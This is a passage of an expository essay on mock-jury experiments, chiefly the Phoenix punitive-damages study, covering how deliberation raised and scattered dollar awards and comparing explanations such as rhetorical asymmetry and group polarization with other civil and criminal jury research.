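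These changes were fairly small, and none of the eight average ratings moved by as much as one point on the nine-point scale. But because ratings rose for the severe cases and fell for the mild ones, juries separated the cases more clearly than individuals did. Differences among the cases accounted for 53 percent of the variation in jury ratings, compared with 34 percent for individual ratings. A court would presumably welcome this, since it wants serious and minor misconduct treated differently. However, some of the improvement comes from combining six opinions and would have occurred without discussion.

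### Dollar awards moved up

Dollar awards followed a different pattern, with juries awarding more than individuals in every case in the table except the two mildest, where the median stayed the same. The increase was much larger in the serious cases. Of all fifteen cases, the five with the highest awards averaged $750,000 among individuals and $3.7 million among juries, about five times as much. The average for the middle five roughly doubled, from $380,000 to $800,000, and the average for the bottom five rose slightly, from $25,000 to $30,000.

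In the baldness cure case, juries on average favored a slightly milder punishment than individuals did, but their median award was a third higher. A harsher view of the company's conduct cannot explain that increase.

Comparing all the individuals with all the juries does not show how any particular jury changed. When Schkade and colleagues compared each jury with its own members, 83 percent of the non-zero awards exceeded the median of the figures that members had written privately before deliberating. In 27 percent, the award was at least as high as the highest of those figures.

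The 83 percent figure covers only juries that awarded something, so it leaves out those that fell from a median above zero to an award of zero. Few of the omitted juries can have been ones where most members wanted an award, since only 2 percent of such juries awarded nothing. The evenly split juries matter more, because over half of them ended at zero. Including all the omitted juries would lower the 83 percent somewhat, but it would not change the result for juries that decided to make the company pay.

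In 27 percent of the juries that made an award, discussion produced an amount at least as high as both the median and the mean, since neither can exceed the highest figure that goes into it. The 27 percent figure therefore holds whichever one researchers use to measure the shift. The other awards above the median may have been above or below the mean.

In one example that Sunstein gives from the raw data, jurors privately chose $200,000, $300,000, $2 million and, in three cases, $10 million, then agreed on $15 million. In another, the private figures Sunstein lists are $200,000, $500,000, $2 million, $5 million and $10 million, and the jury awarded $50 million, five times what its most severe member had chosen. Sunstein notes that these cases are extreme, but they show that deliberation can do more than produce a compromise between the jurors' starting positions.

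Such an outcome was more likely when jurors viewed the case more seriously. In the draft, Schkade and colleagues grouped juries by their members' average punishment rating. As that average rose, awards more often exceeded the jury's median and more often matched or exceeded its highest member's figure. When the average was 7 or higher, every jury's award did both. Very few juries can have been in that top group, since only 20 gave a rating of 7 and only 12 gave the maximum of 8.

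### The deliberation shift measure

The jury that went from a median of $2 million to an award of $50 million multiplied its figure by 25. A jury that went from a median of $2,000 to an award of $50,000 would have done the same, but few people would care as much. Averages of such changes are hard to interpret because a few enormous awards can dominate them. Dollar changes and ratios are also hard to compare with changes on a scale from 0 to 8.

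Schkade and colleagues got around these difficulties with the deliberation shift measure (DSM), which uses only the order of the figures. They place the jury's verdict among its six members' private judgments and rank all seven from lowest to highest. A verdict in the middle has rank 4. A verdict below every juror has rank 1, and one above every juror has rank 7, so the largest possible move is three places in either direction. For a jury of six,

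DSM = (rank of the verdict − 4) / 3 × 100%

Suppose the six jurors who privately favored $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $1 million and $10 million agree on $750,000. Four of them wanted less and two wanted more, so the verdict has rank 5. That is one place above the middle rank, and the maximum is three, so the DSM is 33 percent. A verdict of $150,000 would have rank 3 and a DSM of −33 percent.

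The same calculation works for ratings, so the researchers could compare shifts on the two scales without deciding how many dollars a rating point is worth. Like the median, the DSM is insensitive to outliers. It would still be 33 percent if the sixth juror had written $100 million.

The DSM measures how consistently discussion pushes juries up or down, but not how far. With the same six jurors, verdicts of $450,000 and $950,000 both have rank 5. Verdicts of $11 million and $500 million both have the maximum DSM of 100 percent, although the second is 45 times as large.

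### Did deliberation make juries less predictable?

Discussion may also have made awards less predictable, depending on how one measures their spread and whether one compares deliberating juries with individuals or with statistical juries, whose members never talk.

In the draft, Schkade and colleagues reported that the standard deviation of jury awards (a measure of how far they typically fall from the average) was about $14.1 million, compared with about $2.7 million for the medians of the juries' members. Jury awards were also more spread out within each of the fifteen cases, so the difference did not arise only because juries distinguished better between mild and serious cases.

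But a rise in awards would increase the standard deviation even if juries agreed just as well as before, since multiplying every award also multiplies the gaps between them. The researchers therefore checked whether the spread had increased more than they would expect from the rise in awards. They compared the average award with the standard deviation for each case and found essentially the same relationship for juries and individuals. They concluded that higher awards accounted for most of the extra spread, and that erratic deliberation had contributed relatively little.

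This reasoning shows that juries were about as erratic as single jurors, given the size of their awards, but it doesn't explain why they weren't steadier. Combining six opinions should make a jury's verdict considerably steadier than one person's. If deliberating juries were no steadier than individuals, something in the discussion must have canceled that benefit.

In the final article, Schkade and colleagues divided awards by the median award, which removes the effect of generally higher awards, and compared deliberating juries with statistical ones. Only one award in ten falls below the 10th percentile, and only one in ten exceeds the 90th. The table shows both percentiles as multiples of the median and as amounts for a case in which the best guess is an award of $2 million.

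| | 10th percentile divided by median | 90th percentile divided by median | Range when the best guess is $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical juries | about 0.35 | 4.11 | $0.69 million to $8.22 million |
| Deliberating juries | about 0.15 | 7.74 | $0.30 million to $15.48 million |

A company facing a deliberating jury would have to allow for an award almost twice as high as a company facing a statistical jury would. The 90th percentile is about 12 times the 10th for statistical juries and about 50 times for deliberating ones. The company's best guess is the same in both rows, so the severity shift alone cannot explain the difference. Deliberation raised awards and made them proportionally more variable.

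Deliberating juries were still proportionally more consistent than people judging alone. In the case of the child who swallowed the medicine, private awards ranged from $50,000 at the 10th percentile to $10 million at the 90th, a factor of 200. Jury awards ranged from $1 million to $50 million, a factor of 50. In dollars, however, the juries varied more, with a gap of $49 million between the two percentiles, compared with about $10 million for private awards. The analysis included only about 27 juries per case, so the percentiles for a single case depend on two or three verdicts at each end, but the other serious cases in the draft show the same pattern.

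If the logarithms of individual awards follow a bell curve, the median of six awards has a little under half the logarithmic spread of a single award. That would reduce a factor of 200 to about 12, which is what the researchers found for statistical juries overall. Deliberating juries, with a factor of about 50, kept only some of the benefit of combining opinions.

The answer to the question in the draft's title therefore depends on the comparison. Juries were less erratic than individuals in proportional terms, and differences among the cases explained 54 percent of the variation in the logarithms of jury awards, compared with 31 percent for individuals. But jury awards were more erratic than the median of the same six people's individual figures would have been. The second comparison is better for judging the effect of discussion.

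### Agreeing on a rating did not settle the amount

Each jury gave both a punishment rating and a dollar award, so Schkade and colleagues could also compare the awards of juries that chose the same rating. The most common rating other than zero was 4, which 90 juries chose. Their median award was $825,000, but the 10th and 90th percentiles were $200,000 and $5 million, and one jury awarded $100 million. Among the 12 juries that chose the maximum rating, the same percentiles were $1 million and $100 million.

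Half an hour of discussion may have given the members of each jury a shared sense of what "substantial" punishment means in dollars, since most juries agreed on an amount. But each jury settled on its own conversion from ratings to dollars, without knowing what other juries had chosen. The order of the tasks made no significant difference, so juries that agreed on a rating first did not arrive at noticeably more predictable amounts.

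To see what this would mean for a court, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of juries, each with one randomly chosen jury for each of the fifteen cases, and compared their verdicts. The average correlation between two sets was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. The correlation between one set's ratings and the other set's dollar awards was 0.33. A lawyer trying to predict a jury's award would therefore have done slightly better with another jury's rating than with its dollar award.

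The Phoenix experiment found the same moral agreement as the Austin study. Texans and Arizonans ranked the ten cases that appeared in both experiments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for punishment ratings and 0.98 for dollar awards. In Phoenix, the average ratings given by men and women had a correlation of 0.99, and those given by white and Hispanic participants had a correlation of 0.92. Deliberation did not undo this agreement about right and wrong. As in the earlier study, most of the difficulty arose when people had to set a dollar amount for the punishment.

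### Would twelve jurors be steadier?

Many real juries have twelve members, but the juries in the experiment had six. Schkade and colleagues estimated the spread for twelve-member juries by dividing their ratios by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. This adjustment comes from a standard statistical result. When people's opinions are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so doubling the group divides the error by √2.

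That rule applies to distances from the average, which one finds by subtraction. The researchers' ratios come from division, so the rule seems to call for logarithms, which turn ratios into distances. If *r* is the 90th percentile divided by the median for juries of six, the two methods give

- direct division: *r* / √2
- logarithms: log *r* / √2, which means raising *r* to the power 1/√2, or about 0.71

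A simple case shows that the logarithmic method is right. Suppose that all juries of six gave identical awards. The 90th percentile would equal the median, so *r* would be 1. Juries of twelve should then be identical too, and the logarithmic method again gives 1. Direct division gives 0.71, which is impossible because the 90th percentile cannot be below the median.

Dividing *r* directly gives noticeably higher estimates than dividing its logarithm. For deliberating juries, *r* is 7.74. Direct division reduces it to 5.47, so when the best guess is $2 million, the 90th percentile for twelve jurors would be about $10.9 million. With logarithms, the ratio is 4.25 and the amount is about $8.5 million. For statistical juries, the two methods give about $5.8 million and $5.4 million. Direct division overstates how unpredictable large deliberating juries are, but deliberating juries have the wider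 range under either method.

Neither calculation can replace running the experiment with twelve people. The square-root rule applies to combining independent opinions, and jurors' opinions are not independent once they talk to each other. Twelve people might correct an extreme member more easily than six, but they might also be more likely to include a persuasive person who wants a very large award. Deliberation undid some of the benefit of combining six opinions, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit of adding six more would remain.

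### What happened to small awards

The draft and final versions of the paper differ most on small awards. In the draft, Schkade and colleagues wrote that deliberation made large awards much larger and "small awards smaller still." They presented this as group polarization, in which discussion pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In the final version, they kept this two-way pattern only for ratings. For dollar awards, they described a general shift toward severity, which they explained by saying that arguments for higher awards were more persuasive than arguments for lower ones.

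The draft's figures support the later account. The median jury award was not lower than the median individual award in any of the fifteen cases. The draft notes this and suggests that awards in the mildest cases did not fall only because they could not go below zero. That may be true of the three cases in which the median was already zero, but it does not explain the baldness cure and computer monitor cases, where the median individual awards were $75,000 and $50,000. Juries gave lower ratings than individuals in both cases, yet their awards were higher in one and the same in the other.

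The draft also reported that whenever the members' average rating was below 1, the jury's award was at or below the lowest amount that any of them had written. We would expect this from a majority vote even if discussion made no one more lenient. In a case that nearly everyone considers trivial, at least one juror will probably have written zero, so a jury that awards nothing matches its lowest member. Sunstein now describes the shift as the final article does, and states that low awards also rose.

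Once a Phoenix jury had decided that a company should pay something, discussion was much more likely to raise the amount than to lower it. A company accused of minor misconduct could therefore hope for a jury that awarded nothing, but it had little reason to hope that discussion would reduce an award. If discussion simply amplified whatever a group already thought, such a company could hope for a lower award from a jury than from the jury's average member.

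### Higher awards and better awards

These results do not show whether the juries' awards were worse than the jurors' private figures. Schkade and colleagues wrote that, without an independent theory of what awards should be, they could not rule out the hopeful conclusion that the increase reflected the benefits of discussion. Jurors might have understood the case better after hearing what others had noticed. In the Glover case, for instance, a juror who had concentrated on the child's injuries might have learned from another to take the company's memo more seriously.

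But they did not think the evidence supported this hope. Even a juror who argued convincingly that the company had behaved badly would probably have no good reason to prefer $4 million to $1 million. The same objection applies to the private figures, as they acknowledged, so it gives no reason to trust the lower amounts either.

They were more confident that greater unpredictability is bad, and called it "unambiguously worse in itself." It makes companies that behaved the same way pay very different amounts, and may lead some to take excessive precautions. But elsewhere in the draft they conceded that a wide range of awards, including a few very high ones, might discourage misconduct better than any realistic alternative. If so, some unpredictability could be worth accepting, although it would still be unfair to the company that happened to get the harshest jury.

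The draft also contains a joke proposal to ban deliberation and use the mean of the jurors' individual figures. The median would suit the proposal's purpose better because it is less sensitive to one extreme juror. Taking the median of six private figures would have reduced the ratio of the 90th percentile award to the 10th from about 50 to about 12. It would also have greatly reduced the typical award in the most serious cases, and the experiment cannot show whether the companies in those cases would then have paid too little.

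## Explanations for the severity shift

The Phoenix jurors' awards rose when they deliberated, but the experiment alone does not show why. In the published article, Schkade and colleagues attributed the rise to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. If they are right, the side arguing for a higher award has an advantage whenever a jury discusses dollar amounts, regardless of the case or the jurors' initial views.

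### The advantage of arguing for more

In the case of the child who swallowed allergy medicine, the company earned $100–200 million a year. A juror who wanted a larger award might say that $1 million is less than four days' profit for a company earning $100 million, so its executives would barely notice. If the group moved to $5 million, the same juror could say that this was still less than three weeks' profit. A juror who wanted a smaller award might reply that the caps usually worked. That reply is relevant to how badly the company behaved, but it gives the group no reason to prefer $1 million to $5 million, and it can sound like an excuse for the company. Because the argument for more works equally well at every amount, the award could easily exceed every figure the jurors had written down.

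To test their idea, Schkade and colleagues asked 87 law students at the University of Chicago whether it would be harder to argue for a higher award or a lower one. Fifty-five percent (about 48 students) said a lower award, 15 percent (about 13) said a higher one, and 30 percent said neither was harder. The difference between the first two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

The survey measured students' expectations without having them try to persuade anyone. Those expectations are some evidence about real discussions, since jurors would probably use the same arguments that came to the students' minds. Expectations might even affect deliberation directly, if jurors who think a low figure is hard to defend keep quiet. But people can be wrong about what persuades others, and a student who called a position hard to argue for may have meant only that it would be unpopular. Law students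 also have more practice at arguing than most jurors do. Recorded deliberations would provide better evidence, because researchers could count the arguments on each side and see which ones came before a change in the proposed amount.

The survey also does not explain why punishment ratings shifted differently from dollar awards. If arguments for severity were generally stronger, discussion should have raised the ratings in every case, but it lowered them in the milder Phoenix cases. The asymmetry must therefore be specific to dollars. In the earlier Austin study, people made larger awards against larger companies but did not want to punish them more severely. This suggests that arguments about what a company can afford may matter only when jurors convert severity into dollars. If so, the shift should be smaller when the defendant is a small firm or when jurors know nothing about its profits.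 The Phoenix experiment cannot test this because all fifteen companies had profits in the same range.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

Psychologists had known since the 1960s that a group's decision can differ from its members' typical view. For a master's thesis in 1961, James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students dilemmas such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail but would pay much more if it succeeded. Each student chose the lowest chance of success at which he would recommend the risk, and then a group discussed the dilemma and agreed on an answer. The groups tended to accept worse odds than their members had on average. This result, which became known as the risky shift, surprised people who expected committees to be cautious.

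The term "risky shift" was too narrow, because on a few dilemmas, including one about an engaged couple who had begun to quarrel, groups became more cautious than their members. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported in 1969 that discussion had similar effects on political attitudes. French students who already admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after talking about him, and their negative attitudes toward Americans became more negative. In each case, people moved further in the direction they already leaned.

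Researchers call such a movement a choice shift when it appears in the group's decision, and group polarization when it appears in the members' private opinions after discussion. If jurors agreed to $4 million to finish the job but still privately preferred $1 million, that would be a choice shift without polarization. The Phoenix jurors did not give a second private judgment on a scale after discussing it, so the experiment measured only choice shifts and cannot show how many jurors came to believe in the awards they signed.

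Social comparison and persuasive arguments could both produce these shifts. In social comparison, people want others to think well of them, and many like to see themselves as a little more daring, or a little more opposed to corporate misconduct, than the average person. A juror who privately chose 5 out of 8 may move up after learning that everyone else is at 5 or 6, because a 5 no longer stands out. Persuasive arguments work through the information jurors share. If a case has six points against the company and two in its favor, each juror might start out having noticed three of the six and one of the two. After half an hour, everyone may have heard all eight, which gives each juror three new reasons to be severe and only one to be lenient. In a case with mostly mitigating facts, the same process would make the jurors more lenient.

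Experiments support both mechanisms. In 1967, Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt found that groups shifted after members only showed one another their answers, though less than groups that talked. In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur designed discussions in which members could not be sure of one another's real positions, and opinions still moved with the arguments. Daniel Isenberg reviewed this research in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

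An argument can persuade jurors to raise an award without being a good reason to raise it. *Indignation* (Sunstein and Kahneman, 2007) describes an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland about a man shot during a robbery. Participants thought he should receive more compensation if he had been in an unfamiliar store because his usual one was closed, and the median amounts differed by $100,000. When other people saw both versions, 90 percent said the compensation should be the same. A juror who noticed such a detail could mention it to the others, and the award might rise for a reason that most of them would reject if they thought about it.

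Both mechanisms depend on other people. A simpler, competing explanation is that jurors changed their minds because they had more time to think. Sunstein and Kahneman suggest that reflection generally weakens indignation, although it can also awaken concern in people who felt none. On that view, half an hour of thinking alone should have lowered awards in the most shocking cases, but group awards rose most in those cases. The experiment did not settle the question because it had no jurors who reconsidered a case alone for 30 minutes.

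### Polarization and the two scales

Group polarization describes the ratings well, since discussion moved them away from the middle of the scale in both directions, as either mechanism predicts. In a serious case, most of the arguments are about misconduct, and the admirable position is to be tough on it. In a case like the escalator accident, most jurors see bad luck, and reasons not to punish the company are easier to find.

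In serious cases, polarization also correctly predicts that deliberation will raise dollar awards. Sunstein gives the example of a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht. Individuals were outraged and juries more so, and the median award rose from $450,000 among individuals to $1 million among juries.

But the increase in severity was much too small to account for the increase in money. In Phoenix, individuals on average rated the injury from a molten sulphur container at 5.52 and the secretary's illness from a computer monitor at 2.56. Their median awards were $1.5 million and $50,000. The 2.96-point difference in ratings therefore corresponded to a 30-fold difference in awards, or a little more than a tripling per point. Juries rated the sulphur case 0.31 points higher than individuals did. At that rate, the higher rating would raise the award by about 40 percent, to roughly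 $2.1 million, but juries awarded $10 million. In the allergy medicine case, the rating rose by 0.13 points, enough to raise the award by about 16 percent, whereas the award quadrupled. These are rough calculations from averages, and people may use the top of a bounded scale sparingly, but the higher ratings leave most of the increase in awards unexplained.

The milder cases are even harder to explain this way, because juries rated the maker of the baldness cure more leniently than individuals did but still awarded higher damages against it.

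Polarization could still explain the severity shift, but only if people treat zero as neutral on the dollar scale and the middle as neutral on the rating scale. Every juror who wants to award something would then lean toward punishment, and polarization would raise the award in all such juries. Zero can't be neutral on both scales, because it also means "no punishment" on the rating scale, where juries that started at 2 or 3 tended to move down. People might treat the scales differently because the rating scale has a visible middle and the dollar scale has none, but nobody predicted this before seeing the results. Polarization and rhetorical asymmetry are also compatible. The asymmetry could be a special form of the persuasive-arguments mechanism, in which the pool of arguments is always lopsided when the subject is money.

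### Do juries settle on the mean?

A more mundane explanation is that the jurors averaged their figures. A few very large private awards pull the mean well above the median, so a jury that settled on its mean would show a severity shift even if no argument had favored either side.

Schkade and colleagues tested whether juries average their members' private figures by checking how well the mean and median of those figures predicted the verdict. The mean explained 4 percent of the variance in jury awards, and the median explained 26 percent. If juries were averaging, the mean would have predicted awards better than the median. Even the median is a poor guide, since it leaves almost three quarters of the variance unexplained.

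The awards that matched or exceeded the highest private figure are even stronger evidence against averaging, because an average can reach the highest figure only when everyone has chosen the same amount. In Sunstein's example of a jury that agreed on $15 million, the mean of the private figures was $5.4 million and the median was $6 million, so averaging would have produced a slight shift toward leniency.

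If juries averaged their members' figures, the shift would also be larger when one juror's figure was far above the others, because the mean would then be well above the median. Yet juries that began in disagreement shifted no more than the rest. Some juries may well have averaged, but averaging is not the general explanation for the shift.

### Unanimity and holdouts

Every Phoenix jury had to reach a unanimous verdict, so each juror had a veto. A juror who insisted on $10 million could force the others to choose between a higher award and no verdict. In another of Sunstein's examples, the private figures he lists are $2 million, $2 million, $2.5 million, $50 million and $100 million, and the jury awarded $100 million. The most severe juror might have refused to compromise or might have had the best arguments, but we cannot tell which from these figures.

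Under a unanimity rule, a juror who insists on a low award, such as $50,000, can block agreement as easily as one who insists on a high award. Holdouts would raise awards in general only if jurors who want more are more stubborn than those who want less. That is possible, since an outraged juror may care more about the result than one who finds the case unremarkable. But the juries also needed unanimity for their ratings, which moved in both directions, so the rule itself does not favor severity. Holdouts should also matter most on juries whose members begin far apart, but those juries did not shift more than the others. This evidence is incomplete because 93 juries never agreed on a dollar amount, and those juries probably included the most stubborn jurors.

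The decision rule may still affect how jurors influence one another. *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence* (Kaplan and Miller, 1987) distinguished influence through facts and arguments from influence through knowledge of others' preferences. In the study, mock juries set either compensatory or exemplary (punitive) damages, under either a unanimity or a majority rule. Discussions of compensatory damages relied more on facts and arguments, while discussions of exemplary damages relied more on appeals to other jurors' preferences, especially when the jury had to be unanimous. This suggests that social pressure plays a larger role in punitive awards than the phrase "rhetorical asymmetry" implies. But social pressure can lower an award as well as raise it, so it does not explain the direction of the shift.

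*The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, a pilot study, points out that a juror who changes position may have thought carefully about the evidence, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of pressure. To tell careful thought from pressure, researchers need to ask jurors privately afterwards whether they still agree with the verdict.

### A scale with no top

The dollar scale might favor increases because it stops at zero but has no upper limit. A jury can always name an amount above its highest member's figure, whereas six jurors who have all chosen 8, the top of the punishment scale, cannot go higher. But most of the juries that made an award also had plenty of room to move down. If the median is $1 million, a jury can award $100,000 as easily as $10 million, so the lack of an upper limit does not explain why it would choose a large increase.

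The way jurors compromise on dollar amounts could help explain the severity shift. Suppose six jurors' private figures run from $50,000 to $10 million. If they split the difference between the two extremes in dollars, they get about $5 million. If they split it by ratio, choosing an amount about 14 times the lowest figure and one-fourteenth of the highest, they get about $707,000. Splitting the difference in dollars therefore favors the juror with the highest figure. This could raise many awards above the jurors' median even if no one makes a better argument, but it could not raise an award above the highest juror's figure.

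The lack of a modulus could also make jurors easier to persuade, since they may readily give up a somewhat arbitrary figure when someone proposes another. This would help explain why dollar awards moved so much more than ratings. But it would let awards move easily in either direction, so something else must explain why they rose. In this experiment, case materials that favored the plaintiffs could have pushed them upward.

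Later work has not clearly separated these mechanisms. Parkinson and Baddeley, in *Group Decision-Making*, report that groups in jury-like experiments had a significant tendency to compromise, and that the extent of compromise depended partly on how generous the group was overall. Sunstein's most extreme juries may therefore not be typical. There is also little research on how groups discuss blame. *What do other people think he deserves?* (2023), on social influence in discussions of a violent offender, found only a few earlier studies to review. In one of them, Samuel Sommers compared all-White mock juries of six with juries of four White and two Black members in a sexual assault case. The mixed juries discussed more facts and made fewer errors, largely because the White jurors behaved differently. A jury's composition can therefore change both which arguments its members hear and how they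 respond to them. But nearly all the juries acquitted or failed to agree, so Sommers could not measure an effect on verdicts.

### Why criminal mock juries become more lenient

Discussion does not always make people more punitive. Mock criminal juries convict less readily than their members' first votes suggest. In 1988, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr combined the results of earlier mock-jury studies and found that a faction favoring acquittal was more likely to prevail than an equally large faction favoring conviction. *A Jury of One*, a study of jurors from real criminal trials, summarizes this research as showing that a minority arguing for acquittal has an easier task than one arguing for conviction.

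The usual explanation is the standard of proof. MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, describes a model in which each juror compares the perceived weight of the evidence, *X*, with a threshold, *c*:

convict if *X* > *c*; acquit if *X* < *c*

Requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt sets *c* high. A juror who favors acquittal then has to raise only one serious doubt, while a juror who favors conviction has to answer every serious doubt raised. This is also a rhetorical asymmetry, but it has a known legal source and helps the defendant.

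The experimental support is mixed. MacCoun had 321 people judge a simulated car theft. Some were instructed to use the reasonable-doubt standard, and others the preponderance of the evidence, which only required them to decide which side had the stronger evidence. As expected, more people convicted under the lower standard. The groups that deliberated also showed the leniency asymmetry, but the results did not support the hypothesis that the reasonable-doubt standard had caused it. A new experiment in MacCoun and Kerr's 1988 article did support the hypothesis. Groups favored acquittal under the reasonable-doubt standard and were about evenly balanced under the preponderance standard.

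Studies of real trials also conflict. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, studied 79 criminal trials in Indiana and found no leniency. Of the juries without a two-thirds majority on the first vote, 75 percent convicted. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argued that the coding in such field studies had hidden some of the leniency. They corrected the coding in three of these studies and found an asymmetry in favor of acquittal, though a weaker one than in mock juries. They think it is weaker because the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in experiments, where researchers deliberately choose close cases.

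In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine reviews an older survey that also found lenient juries. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19 percent of trials and harsher in 3 percent. This is weaker evidence about the effect of discussion, because the jurors may have been more lenient than the judge before they deliberated.

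The Phoenix juries showed no severity shift in deciding whether to punish, since evenly divided juries made an award slightly less than half the time. American law sets a standard of proof for that decision, which in most states is clear and convincing evidence, but jurors who are unsure between $1 million and $4 million have no similar rule requiring them to choose the lower amount. The side supported by a shared norm may therefore have the advantage in discussion. In a criminal trial, that norm is the protection of the accused, but when a jury is choosing an amount for a profitable company to pay, it may be the idea that the punishment has to hurt the company.

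*The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making* offers some direct evidence of a pro-plaintiff norm in civil cases. Groups in that experiment gave higher awards than individuals did. The norm affected members' opinions when groups discussed a case without having to decide it, but not when they had to reach a decision. This pattern suggests that members influenced one another, rather than that the shift came from the mechanics of reaching agreement, such as averaging or vetoes.

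Comparing criminal and civil juries cannot show whether the norm causes the severity shift, because guilty verdicts and punitive awards also differ in scale. A criminal jury chooses between two outcomes and cannot reach a verdict more severe than its most severe member favors. To separate the two influences, researchers could keep the dollar scale but tell some civil mock juries to resolve any doubt about the amount in the defendant's favor. If the norm is responsible, the shift should shrink or reverse in those juries.

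## Other mock-jury experiments and criticisms of the design

The Phoenix jurors heard a one-page case with no witnesses or experts, and nobody suggested an amount to them. If awards rose only under those conditions, the severity shift would matter much less to real courts. In two more realistic experiments in Illinois, jurors watched films in which both sides presented evidence. The juries again awarded more than their typical member had wanted, although the money was for compensation instead of punishment.

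### An antitrust case with a figure from each side

Diamond and Casper's *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992) describes an experiment with people who had reported for jury duty in Cook County, Illinois. They watched a 75-minute trial in which a road construction company sued two suppliers from which it had bought crushed rock. The suppliers had illegally agreed to charge the same price. An earlier trial had established that the agreement existed, so the jurors only had to decide how much it had cost the construction company. The company's expert estimated the loss at $490,000 and conceded that it might be as low as $420,000. The suppliers' expert estimated it at $35,000 and conceded that it might be as high as $105,000.

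Each juror privately wrote down an award. The researchers then randomly chose six people from each panel, sent them to lunch together and asked them to agree on a verdict. The 70 juries deliberated for an average of 34 minutes, and all but one reached a verdict.

Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, report an average private award of $213,270 and an average jury award of $269,945, about 27 percent more. Both figures are means, so the difference does not come from comparing a mean with a median. The increase is much smaller than in the most serious Phoenix cases, where typical awards rose about fivefold, but a fivefold increase here would have taken the average award to more than twice what the plaintiff's expert had claimed.

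Diamond and Casper also used recordings of the deliberations to check whether juries simply average their members' figures. Someone proposed averaging in only eight of 60 transcripts. Seven of those juries calculated an average, and four adopted it as their verdict. Those four had debated the evidence for as long as the others.

*Determining Punitive Damages* (Robbennolt, 2002), a review of research on how jurors set awards, summarizes Diamond and Casper's explanations for the higher awards. Jurors with low private figures were less likely to propose them to the group, so the amounts discussed were higher than those the members privately favored. Forepersons had tended to write higher figures than other jurors, and they had more influence on the verdict. Discussion also made jurors blame the suppliers more, and how much jurors blamed them was related to their awards.

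The silence of jurors who favored low awards fits the theory of rhetorical asymmetry, in which low awards are harder to defend. It is better evidence than the Chicago law students' predictions because it comes from people who actually had to decide whether to speak. The foreperson probably contributed less. The median of a jury's private figures explained 36 percent of the variation in verdicts, and adding the foreperson's figure raised this only to 39 percent.

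The change in blame is evidence against the idea that the juries had simply reasoned their way to a better answer. American antitrust law triples the jury's award as punishment, and Diamond and Casper designed the experiment mainly to test different ways of handling this rule. In five of the six versions, the judge told jurors to award only what the company had lost. Blaming the suppliers more was no reason to think that the company had lost more money.

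### A longer trial about beryllium

The second experiment used a two-and-a-half-hour trial. A plasterer named Thomas Boyd blamed his lung disease on a fireproofing spray containing beryllium, a toxic metal, while the manufacturer blamed his smoking. Diamond and colleagues adapted the script from real asbestos trials and changed the substance so that jurors would not rely on what they had heard about asbestos. They recruited 1,042 adults and assigned 720 of them to 120 juries of six. Liability was a close question, with 51 percent of jurors privately favoring Boyd.

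The table compares 24 juries that awarded compensation with 97 jurors who had privately favored an award. Because a few private figures were enormous, the researchers also calculated trimmed results, lowering the highest 3 percent of awards to the 97th percentile.

| | Private awards | Private awards, trimmed | Jury awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic losses: mean | $1,919,637 | $374,431 | $412,491 |
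| Economic losses: median | $340,000 | $343,000 | $382,500 |
| Pain and suffering: mean | $2,301,969 | $291,660 | $486,097 |
| Pain and suffering: median | $100,000 | $100,000 | $162,500 |

Juries raised both kinds of award relative to the median or the trimmed mean, but they cut the award for economic losses by almost 80 percent relative to the untrimmed mean. Discussion evidently protected Boyd's opponent from a few jurors with extreme views while raising the award that a typical juror would have made.

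Some of the increase in awards for economic losses may have been a correction. Boyd's experts had estimated $300,000 in lost wages, $18,500 in past medical bills and $4,000 a year for future treatment, which Boyd could expect to need for about 16 more years given his life expectancy. These add up to $382,500, the same as the median jury award. The median juror had privately written about $40,000 less. Perhaps some jurors had forgotten the future treatment or had not multiplied it by 16, and others reminded them. If so, discussion brought the award closer to the evidence, at least for jurors who believed Boyd's experts.

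Jurors had no reference point for pain and suffering, and the median award for it rose by 63 percent, compared with about 12 percent for economic losses. We would expect this if discussion moves awards more easily when jurors have no reference point, but 24 juries are too few to be sure the difference is real.

### What happened to punitive awards in the beryllium case

The beryllium jurors also considered punitive damages, which Stephan Landsman and colleagues analyzed in a separate 1998 article. Michael Saks, one of the researchers, later reread those results for the legal scholar Neil Vidmar. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) quotes Saks's conclusion that it was "not apparent" that deliberation had amplified the awards. Saks wrote that when jurors had heard all the evidence in a single trial, a jury could be expected to award less than an individual who had not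 deliberated.

The expected award is the chance of an award multiplied by its average size, so it can fall even when the awards themselves rise. Suppose half of individuals would make the defendant pay, and would award $1 million on average. Their expected award is $500,000. If only a fifth of juries make the defendant pay, but they award $2 million on average, the expected award is $400,000. The defendant is better off on average with a jury, even though the juries that punish it award twice as much on average.

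Something similar may have happened here, since only 24 of the 120 juries appear in the comparison of compensatory awards even though about half of the jurors had favored Boyd. Discussion can also favor defendants when juries decide whether to impose punitive damages at all. Robbennolt describes a study by Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne in which 121 mock juries decided only that question, and evenly divided juries more often decided against punishment. A few huge private figures could also have raised the individuals' expected award in the beryllium case, as they raised the mean for compensation. Saks's comparison is therefore not strong evidence against a severity shift among juries that have decided to punish, though it shows that deliberation does not always leave defendants worse off overall.

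### The effect of requiring unanimity

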